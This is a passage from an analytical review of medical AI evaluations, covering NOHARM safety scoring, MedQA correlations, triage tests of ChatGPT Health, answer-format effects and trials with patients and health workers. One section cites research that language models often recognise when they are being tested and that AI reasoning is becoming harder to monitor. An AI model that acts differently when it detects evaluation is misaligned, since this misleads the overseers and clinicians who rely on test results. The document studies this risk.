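The NOHARM benchmark comes closest to measuring safety, because it counts how often a model's advice could seriously harm the patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) built it from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They selected 149 candidates from 16,399 consultations at Stanford Health Care and kept 100, ten from each of ten specialties. Specialists corrected the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of the cases, but the cases otherwise keep the uncertainty and distracting details of the original messages.

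The team then had eight language models propose actions, good and bad, that a doctor might take in each case. A physician merged duplicates among the 17,278 proposals, leaving 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action on a nine-point scale, based on whether its benefits outweigh its harms and how badly the patient could suffer if a doctor wrongly took or omitted it. For 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of each other. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

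Because each error has a severity, NOHARM can give dangerous errors more weight than trivial ones. In the version of December 2025, a mild error costs 1 point, a moderate one 5 and a severe one 25, with a maximum of 25 per case. The safety score for a case is:

safety = 1 − (penalty points / 25)

A plan with one moderate and three mild errors loses 8 points and scores 0.68. One severe error or five moderate ones reduce the score to zero. MedQA, by contrast, counts all mistakes equally.

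The June 2026 version adds 1,000 variants of the cases, in which physicians changed details that should not affect the advice. It focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases, so sensitivity to irrelevant changes isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

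Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system's rate was a third lower, and the best system's was 92% lower. This comparison helps put the harm rates in context, but doing nothing is a weak baseline because the patients' doctors were already worried enough to write to a specialist. The team also ran a randomised study of how physicians handle the same cases with and without AI.

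NOHARM measures potential harm as experts judge it, since nobody acted on the models' advice. The experts' ratings reflect practice at academic hospitals, and the cases are mostly puzzling outpatient problems rather than emergencies. The benchmark may also undercount omissions, because eight models drafted its list of actions. If none of them proposed a necessary action, it may be missing from the list, and no model loses marks for leaving it out.

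### How a list of options hides omissions

NOHARM's developers illustrate how it works with a simplified case of a urinary tract infection, much like the MedQA question about the pregnant woman. The appropriate actions include testing the urine, starting a recommended antibiotic and telling the patient which symptoms should bring her back. A model that chooses nitrofurantoin gets full marks on the MedQA question, which doesn't test whether it would also order the urine test or mention the warning signs.

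A list of options can also prompt a model to choose a needed action that it would otherwise have left out. Multiple-choice questions accept only one answer, but a patient may need several things done. If a patient needs eight actions and a model includes each one 95% of the time, an excellent score on an exam, its plan will be complete only 66% of the time (0.95⁸), assuming each action is included independently of the others.

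A model can also make a good impression by recommending little. If a patient needs ten actions and the model recommends three of them and nothing else, its precision, the share of its recommendations that are appropriate, is 100%. Its recall, the share of appropriate actions that it recommends, is only 30%. NOHARM's June version combines the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

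The cautious model in this example gets an F1 of 0.46 before any weighting for severity. Nearly all the models Wu and colleagues tested had lower recall than precision.

### MedQA's correlation with NOHARM

The December version compared the models' NOHARM results with their published scores on MedQA and several general AI benchmarks. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.51 with "restraint", the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate and not merely of doubtful value. No outside benchmark correlated significantly with "completeness", which measures whether the model recommended all the highly appropriate actions.

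The square of a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one score that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. The correlation here is 0.51, so the relation accounts for about 26% of the variation in restraint. With about 30 models, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the shared variance could be anywhere from a few per cent to about half.

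It makes sense that an exam in which candidates reject wrong options would predict restraint better than completeness. But restraint is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI's o3-mini showed the most restraint of any model, at 70.1%, yet OpenAI's models as a group had lower median safety and completeness than the others. Across all the configurations tested, safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. Models with too little restraint made harmful recommendations, while those with too much left out things the patient needed.

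Wu and colleagues concluded in December that common measures of a model's strength do not reliably predict its safety. The June version changes the analysis, relating outside benchmarks to F1 and to severe errors, and its results are much more favourable to the benchmarks, at least across all the models. The table gives the June figures as medians across benchmarks. The last column estimates how often the higher-scoring of two models on a benchmark would also do better on NOHARM, assuming both scores are normally distributed and the relation runs in the expected direction.

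| Comparison | Correlation | Shared variance | Higher scorer also better |
|---|---|---|---|
| December: MedQA and restraint | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| June: benchmarks and F1, all models | 0.79 | 62% | 79% |
| June: benchmarks and F1, top half of models | 0.45 | 20% | 65% |
| June: benchmarks and severe errors, all models | 0.73 | 53% | 76% |
| June: benchmarks and severe errors, top half of models | 0.30 | 9% | 60% |

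The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement between the two versions. In December, all but one of the language models were less than a year old. By June, the team had tested 45, including older generations. Leading models will outscore old or small ones on almost any sensible test, and a few such obvious differences can produce a high correlation.

Range restriction, which also affected the studies of licensed doctors, explains part of the drop in shared variance among the top half of models. With normally distributed scores, removing the lower half of the models would by itself reduce a shared variance of 62% to about 37%, and one of 53% to about 29%. The observed values of 20% and 9% are lower still. The further drop may be chance, because the top half contains only about two dozen models, or the factors that separate good models from one another may differ from those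 that separate good models from bad ones.

### Exams as a screen

Exam benchmarks could be useful for screening even if they aren't accurate, because a screening test only has to remove the worst models with little effort so that researchers can focus on the rest. The June results support this. Across the full range of models, a benchmark score is a fairly good guide to severe errors, so a hospital choosing among 95 models would be sensible to discard those that fail a licensing exam. Running MedQA takes little time and needs no specialists, while NOHARM needed 12,747 expert ratings before anyone could test a single model.

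An exam benchmark is useful for screening only if some candidates fail it, and all the models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested passed MedQA. A hospital choosing a model in 2026 is unlikely to be considering one that fails, so it mainly needs to know which of several strong models to use. Between two models, the one with the higher benchmark score makes fewer severe errors about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

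Among the top models, MedQA scores can hardly predict which will do better on clinical tasks. A score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so the order of the thirteen models above 95% in the Vals AI ranking is largely luck. The June version of NOHARM found that MedQA scores had levelled off near the maximum while NOHARM scores were still rising modestly. At that point a developer could make a model considerably safer, or less safe, without visibly changing its MedQA score.

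Harder exam questions would spread the models' scores out again, but they would not reveal omissions if the answer options still named the action the patient needs. NOHARM avoids this problem without an elaborate simulation. The model still reads a written case and answers once, much as Canadian doctors did in "key feature" problems, where they lost marks for leaving out a necessary step. But each message the model reads was written by a doctor who had already spoken to the patient.

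## Simulated consultations and triage tests

A chatbot that advises patients has to find out what is wrong before it can apply its medical knowledge. Researchers test this with simulated consultations, in which an actor or another language model plays the patient, and with triage tests, in which the model reads a patient's message and decides how urgently the person needs care. These are the closest AI equivalents of the OSCE, and they have exposed failures that MedQA can't. But the results depend heavily on how the model is allowed to answer, and a forced choice can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

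### Models that have to ask

In an early test, Hager and colleagues (2024) used the hospital records of 2,400 real patients who had one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. Each model started with only the patient's history and had to request any physical examination, blood tests or scans before giving a diagnosis. The models were less accurate than doctors and often failed to follow diagnostic guidelines, and their accuracy changed when the same facts were given in a different order. All of them were built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

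CRAFT-MD, which Johri and colleagues published in January 2025, turned written vignettes into conversations. One language model played the patient, and the model being tested played the doctor. GPT-4 and other models of its time diagnosed fewer cases correctly after a conversation than after reading the whole vignette.

AMIE, a Google system trained for diagnostic conversations, did far better. Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, ran an OSCE by text chat in which actors presented 159 scenarios to AMIE and to 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialists who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. Doctors seldom meet a new patient through a chat window, though, and the format suits a system that can write long, considerate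 messages in seconds. The comparison shows that a model can do well on a performance test, not that it would beat the same doctors in their own surgeries. (A later study took AMIE into a clinic.)

Other recent results are similarly mixed. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) summarises two studies. In the first, by Brodeur and colleagues, an advanced model matched or exceeded several hundred physicians on text-based triage and on reasoning under uncertainty. In the second, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases presented in stages. The models were best at the final diagnosis and weakest at the start, when they tended to settle on one possibility but should have kept several open.

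A third study in their review used the script concordance test, which medical schools developed for students. Each item gives a possible diagnosis and a new fact, and the candidate rates how much the fact should raise or lower belief in the diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Ten models scored substantially lower on 750 items than on multiple-choice exams. The models chose the extreme ratings too often and the neutral one too rarely.

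### Headaches with part of the history missing

A model's response to an incomplete history is easier to study when researchers control what is missing. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, simulated 1,000 consultations about headache or facial pain. For each one, a program picked one of 33 diagnoses and a set of symptoms that met the international criteria for it. A scripted doctor asked questions, and a language model answered as the patient. The simulated patients varied in how talkative, precise and frightened they were. The transcripts covered between a fifth and all of the features needed for the diagnosis. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, then read the transcripts but asked no questions themselves.

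With full histories, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities 97.5% of the time, though listing about five diagnoses is easier than naming one. It still recommended routine follow-up or self-management in 7.0% of the cases that threatened the patient's life or sight. With a fifth of the history, it did so in 42.9%. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%. The percentages imply that each group contained a little over 40 emergencies, so GPT-5.2 went from about three unsafe answers to about 18.

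GPT-5.2 became only slightly more cautious as the histories contained fewer facts. Its lists of diagnoses stayed the same length. When asked whether to order a scan or a lumbar puncture, it could reply that deciding on the available information was inappropriate. It gave that reply 5.2% of the time with full histories and 13.8% with the sparsest.

Auger and Scott say that human clinicians would have sought more information or planned for the worst, but they did not have any clinicians read the transcripts. The models could not ask for more information, and the triage question offered four levels of urgency with no way to decline. When a transcript omits that a headache peaked within seconds, anyone could mistake a bleed around the brain for an ordinary headache, especially since every transcript ended with a normal neurological examination. Some doctors would presumably have missed some of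 these emergencies too.

The abstract reports one of the study's most alarming figures, that the models discouraged 100% of lumbar punctures in cases of subarachnoid haemorrhage, the bleed just described. This figure covers only transcripts with 40% of the history or less. Among all the haemorrhage cases in which a puncture was indicated, GPT-5.2 advised against it in 12.5%, or two of the 16 cases implied by the confidence interval. If those 16 include the sparse transcripts, as they seem to, the 100% is based on at most two patients for GPT-5.2.

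The rise in unsafe triage is much better supported, and it limits what we can conclude from the 97.5% score on full histories. A patient alone with a chatbot gives whatever history comes to mind, so the score applies to that patient only if the model draws out the rest.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They then gave the chatbot 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes, for a total of 960 answers. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and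 whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care.

The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating and a single letter:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three doctors had set the correct letters using clinical guidelines, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

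ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52%), choosing C each time. But the 64 answers cover only two scenarios. One, a man or woman with worsening asthma, accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The other is a person with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. A referee of the paper objected that the variants hardly affected the answers, so the team had not really tested the chatbot 960 times.

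The team also added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these cases to the emergency department. Pooling the six scenarios gives an under-triage rate of 17%. This figure is no better than 52% as an estimate of what happens to users, because both depend on which emergencies the team chose to write. The results support the narrower finding that the chatbot recognised classic emergencies but was unreliable with ones that were still developing.

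The test also found a failure unrelated to choosing letters. ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to a suicide crisis line, but in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, and never when the message added normal test results. According to the abstract, the banner appeared more often for patients who described no method. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, it appeared 23 of 96 times without a method and 16 of 96 times with one, but all the banners in each group came from a single scenario. The banner was clearly erratic, but the evidence that less severe cases were more likely to trigger it is weak.

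The chatbot's stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether its answers were correct. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) similarly found that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

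One of the journal's referees asked the team to let the chatbot answer freely and sort the answers afterwards, since patients don't ask for a lettered answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that letters make the results reproducible. They had not tried other wordings of the prompt, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that the error rate was probably a lower bound, because real messages are messier than their vignettes. Pulse Today, a news site for British family doctors, reported OpenAI's objection that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

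### Whether the letters caused the failure

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), first posted in March and heavily revised by October, tested five models on its own asthma case, 25 times in each of two formats. The correct answer was to send the patient to the emergency department. GPT-5.2 did so in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered in free text. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. For three of the five models, then, the multiple-choice format produced a failure on this case that was absent from their free-text advice.

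The March work only weakly supports a general defence of chatbots. Language models generated its 17 scenarios under a physician's direction. The team tested models through a programming interface, not ChatGPT Health itself. The 25 runs were repetitions of one case. Across all the scenarios, natural patient messages raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%, so about three in ten answers were still wrong. The natural condition also changed several things at once, because it dropped both the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the letters.

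The team also got the opposite result with the original study's prompts. On the released asthma prompt that left out measurements, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 variants, even though it had to pick a letter. When the researchers removed the exam-style instructions, it recommended care one level less urgent.

For the October version, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 60 original vignettes through six models, changing one element at a time. They used both the original wording and a doctor-checked rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked for either a multiple-choice letter or free text. With the original wording, letters and free text scored almost the same (81.8% and 80.6%). With the patient's wording, letters scored 84.4% and free text 78.7%. The team now says its earlier claim that natural conversation rescues triage does not hold in general.

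The format mattered far more for the four emergency vignettes on which the 52% figure is based. The table shows how often each system sent the patient to the emergency department. Two AI judges classified the free-text answers, and the table gives a range where they disagreed.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, letter |
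|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with blood tests | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 to 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 to 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

In March, models looked less safe when forced to answer with a letter than when they gave advice in their own words, but in October they looked safer. A benchmark that used only one format could therefore have overstated or understated their safety, and readers could not have told which from the score.

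### Advice that depends on the next message

The 50% figure makes the free-text answers to these emergencies look less urgent than they were. All the under-triaged answers were scored as category C, "within 24 to 48 hours". For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the answers typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they had no way to check. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they scored this advice as category C.

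Using keyword searches, Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate that 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the model did not know, and that 37% asked the patient a direct question. The original prompt had told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for clarification.

The safety of the conditional plan depends on the patient. Patients who have a meter and use it will get to the right place, as will those who read to the end and go to hospital because they have no meter. A patient who takes in only "get seen today" and books an afternoon appointment may not. The letter D is clearer, but chatbot users get the paragraph, so a perfect score by letter can miss a real weakness in how the advice is worded.

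Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose letting the model ask questions, giving it prewritten answers, and then scoring its recommendation. This would test the model's questioning without needing another language model to improvise as the patient. It would be fairer than any of the formats in the table, though it would still assume a patient who answers what the model asks. Bean and colleagues found that simulated users predict real ones poorly.

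### The asthma patient and the answer key

Part of the dispute is medical. The 36-year-old asthma patient has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief, but can still speak in full sentences. In the version with measurements, oxygen saturation is 93 to 94%, peak flow is about 62% of the patient's best, and carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly raised. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat that combination as a sign of impending respiratory failure, citing asthma guidelines. The symptoms-only version removes the measurements but keeps D as the only correct answer, and no format led most of the models to choose it.

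A doctor on Fraile Navarro's team who audited a sample of the answers disagreed that D was the only defensible choice for this patient, and rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. This is one physician's opinion of a small sample weighted towards difficult cases, while the three physicians who reached the opposite view agreed closely with one another. Each of the four co-wrote one of the papers in dispute. Independent emergency doctors who had seen neither paper could probably settle the question in an afternoon.

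The reply does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. When given measurements and required to answer with a letter, the six models sent the asthma patient to the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 variants. The letter format alone can't explain that gap. A weaker model might. The original team's log lists a version of GPT-5-mini behind the product, and GPT-5-mini was the less safe of the two models in the headache simulation. But the six models were tested on only the plainest variant of each vignette. On those same four prompts, ChatGPT Health gave one answer below D, which is too few to show that it was worse.

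### Where the format has its effect

The answer format could change how a model interprets the case, or only how it turns that interpretation into an answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated which of these happens in three small open-weight models, using the same 60 vignettes. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. The classifier did this almost perfectly while the model was processing the patient's story, and equally well whether or not the prompt went on to require a letter as the answer. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter, when activity related to the answer options dominated.

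The near-perfect accuracy probably overstates the classifier's ability. The researchers tested it on one vignette at a time after training it on the other 59, which normally included the same scenario in its other version. It could have done well partly by recognising the scenario. This problem affects both formats alike, so it distorts the comparison between them less. The evidence is also correlational, and the researchers say that the formats may differ in ways they did not measure.

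The direction of the effect varied here too. With patient-style messages, the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 17 percentage points higher when it answered in free text than when it answered by letter. Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points higher by letter, and Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher by letter, although the last difference could easily be due to chance. So no standard correction would turn a score by letter into an estimate of how a model triages in conversation.

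### Models that recognise a test

The Dutch general practitioners in the 1991 study behaved differently when they knew they were sitting an examination. *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that language models can often tell when they are being tested, too. One way to check whether a model has recognised a test is to read the reasoning it writes while it works, but this method may be getting less reliable. Tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Neither finding comes from medicine, and recognising a test does not show that a model acts differently because of it.

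Medical benchmarks may be just as easy to recognise. A message that lists vital signs with reference ranges, forbids questions and asks for one letter looks very little like one a worried person would type on a phone. If a model is more careful when it detects an exam, its score will overstate how carefully it treats patients. The score could also understate this, if the model gives the answer an examiner would probably want in a case where it would have told a patient to go to hospital.

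The format experiments can't isolate the effect of a prompt looking like a test, because rewriting an exam prompt as a patient's message also changes the task. Rethans and colleagues avoided this problem by sending doctors simulated patients whom no doctor identified. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to include test messages in its ordinary traffic that the model could not distinguish from real ones.

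## Trials with users and results from clinics

A chatbot that can solve a medical problem by itself may be little help to a person who has the problem. Triage tests and simulated consultations can't show this because they score only the model's answer, whereas trials with users measure what real people do after reading it. Studies in clinics also track what happens to patients, though serious harm is rare enough that even large studies can miss it.

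### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

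The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without any human user.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action when working alone |
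|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Without a human user, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those participants (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of its responses included one. Participants with a model chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

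The choice of action matters more for safety than the better-known drop from 95% to 34%, and the models were mediocre at it even without users. They chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, so a person who copied out the whole scenario and followed the reply would still have taken the wrong action more than four times in ten.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed. Users added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made odd mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the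 other to lie down in a dark room.

When a model mentioned the right condition, users often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random. The users shouldn't be blamed too harshly, because they had asked for help telling conditions apart and most of the suggestions they received were wrong.

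The participants were not ill and received £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to do so. The scenarios also covered fairly common conditions, which favours people who rely on a search engine and their own knowledge.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the trial can't show how people would fare with a chatbot of late 2026. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. The headache simulation gives some reason for the same doubt, because GPT-5.2, a much later model, became far less safe when the history was incomplete. A newer chatbot could probably help most by asking better questions to get a fuller history.

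### MedQA questions and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' performance on the matching scenario. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 comparisons. The MedQA score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their score for choosing an action in 26. MedQA scores and user scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

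This is direct evidence against the extrapolation step in Kane's scheme, though the comparison is rough. A MedQA question that mentions meningitis may ask which antibiotic to give, while the participant had to decide whether to go to hospital. Each of the ten scenarios has about 24 questions if none counts twice, so chance affects the scores. Three models are too few to show whether the public does better with a model that has a higher MedQA score, which is what a buyer would want to know. The safer conclusion is that a model's high score on questions about a condition does not guarantee that people who use the model will get useful help with that condition.

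Simulated users were not much better at predicting the human results. The team replaced each participant with a language model that played the patient, consulted the same three chatbots and answered the same two questions. These simulated users chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did.

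For the choice of action, the slope of human scores against simulated scores was 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. If simulated users of GPT-4o did ten percentage points better on one scenario than on another, human users did about three points better. For naming conditions, all three slopes were slightly below zero, but not distinguishably so. Simulated patients may still help test whether a model asks the right questions, as in the AMIE tests, but these were a poor substitute for the public.

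### Dividing the fall from 95% to 34%

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how much each difference between the benchmark and the trial contributed to the fall. They used the data from Bean's trial and changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Relevant condition named | Fall |
|---|---|---|
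| Doctors' full scenario, one message | 95% | |
| Patients' own wording, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' own wording, full conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| User's final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The first two falls come from what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which are that a doctor has written the question and that the model answers it in one go. A better benchmark could remove both assumptions, because researchers can test them using only conversations. The last fall comes from outcome assumptions, mainly that whoever reads the model's answer will adopt it. No benchmark can test this without observations of people making decisions, so Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap.

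The models lost 19 points in conversation, which is surprising because doctors use conversation to make up for a vague complaint, so it should improve a diagnosis. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail.

The split of the 31 points between wording and conversation depends on which condition the researchers change first, as they acknowledge. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the doctors' scenario would have scored 85% if the researchers had spread it over a conversation. Changing the conversation first would then lower the score by 10 points, from 95% to 85%, and changing the wording second would lower it by 21, from 85% to 64%. The total is still 31, but now the wording looks like the main problem. The order matters because a model that starts from a complete description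 has less to get wrong in the following messages, so conversation lowers the score less with a doctor's wording than with a patient's.

The task assumptions account for 31 points only if the users' decisions are counted last, although Raman and colleagues add that the figure is the same in either order. In the trial, users kept roughly 53% of the correct suggestions (34% divided by 64%). If they had read the models' answers to the doctors' scenarios and kept the same share, they would have scored about 50%. The users' decisions would then account for about 45 of the 61 points and the task assumptions for only 16. Nobody knows whether they would have kept the same share, since a clearer answer might have persuaded more of them. A small experiment could settle this by showing people those answers and asking what they would do.

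The "about half" figure is therefore a rough guide for one trial with old models, but both parts are large. If a developer had removed both task losses but ignored how people read the advice, roughly 35% to 50% of users would still have failed to identify a relevant condition, depending on how the fall is divided.

Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a card stating its assumptions, such as whether the examples are complete and who makes the final decision. A hospital could then check each assumption against its own plans. Few of the assumptions on a card for MedQA would hold for a patient typing at home.

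### Doctors with a model's advice

Doctors ought to be better than the public at judging a model's suggestions. Wu and colleagues tested this with the NOHARM cases, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice. They had 101 American generalist physicians each write management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window running GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. The order varied between physicians. Because each physician worked under all three conditions, differences in ability between physicians could not explain the result.

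Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. The gap was larger between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, but this comparison is weaker evidence because physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may also have worked harder on the case.

The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. The physicians exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model per case. Wu and colleagues read the transcripts and found many appropriate recommendations from the model that the physicians had left out. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the suggestions alone, evidently because each missed things the other included.

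This doesn't necessarily mean the doctors carelessly ignored good advice. NOHARM's automatic grader often counts an action as omitted when a doctor would take it for granted. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Experienced doctors lost marks on OSCE checklists in much the same way. Some of the missing recommendations would have mattered to a patient, but others would only have made the plan longer.

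### Health workers in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covered 660 patients at two clinics in Kano and had a better standard to judge by, because a physician examined every patient. A community health worker with three years of training saw each patient first, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. The physician examined the patient independently, provided the treatment, and afterwards rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) identify the model as GPT-4 in the study's data package, so this evidence also comes from an old model.

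The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, and for 95% they reported that it had helped them provide better care. The physicians mostly disagreed, finding at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in 0.9 percentage points fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could easily be chance. Their ratings cover about 450 patients because a software fault had revealed the order of the plans in the early weeks. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often (2.5 points below the original 38%), but they included more tests that were useless.

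Laboratory results were similar. The team offered patients with suitable symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The model's comments led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. They also led to 27 extra tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, with one positive result in each group. Treatment did not match patients' actual conditions any better than before.

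One reason is that much of the advice was poor when judged against what the physician did. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers could hardly tell these apart. They followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Missing information explains only a little of the poor advice. When the researchers gave the model the physician's own notes on the patient's symptoms, its advice on tests improved but its advice on prescriptions barely changed.

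The results depended heavily on who judged the plans. Academic physicians, who reviewed the records of 59 patients without meeting them, found an error rate 15.8 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same patients reported a fall of only 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academics saw more value than the examining physicians did in the model's prompts to health workers to deal with the condition. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, or the examining physicians may have known that a patient who had come about something else was unlikely to keep taking medication for it.

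Abaluck and colleagues found weak evidence of one safety benefit, a reduction of about one percentage point in the share of plans that could do the most harm. In the World Bank's version of the paper, they conclude that this kind of support is not yet a public health priority in poorer countries. That conclusion is reasonable for GPT-4 with this prompt, but too broad for language models in general. The health workers also knew that nobody would act on their plans, which may have made them more willing to accept suggestions or less careful in choosing among them.

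### AI Consult in Nairobi

The disagreement between the two groups of reviewers matters for judging AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, provide most of the care there. AI Consult reads the record as the officer types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge, but the officer still makes every decision.

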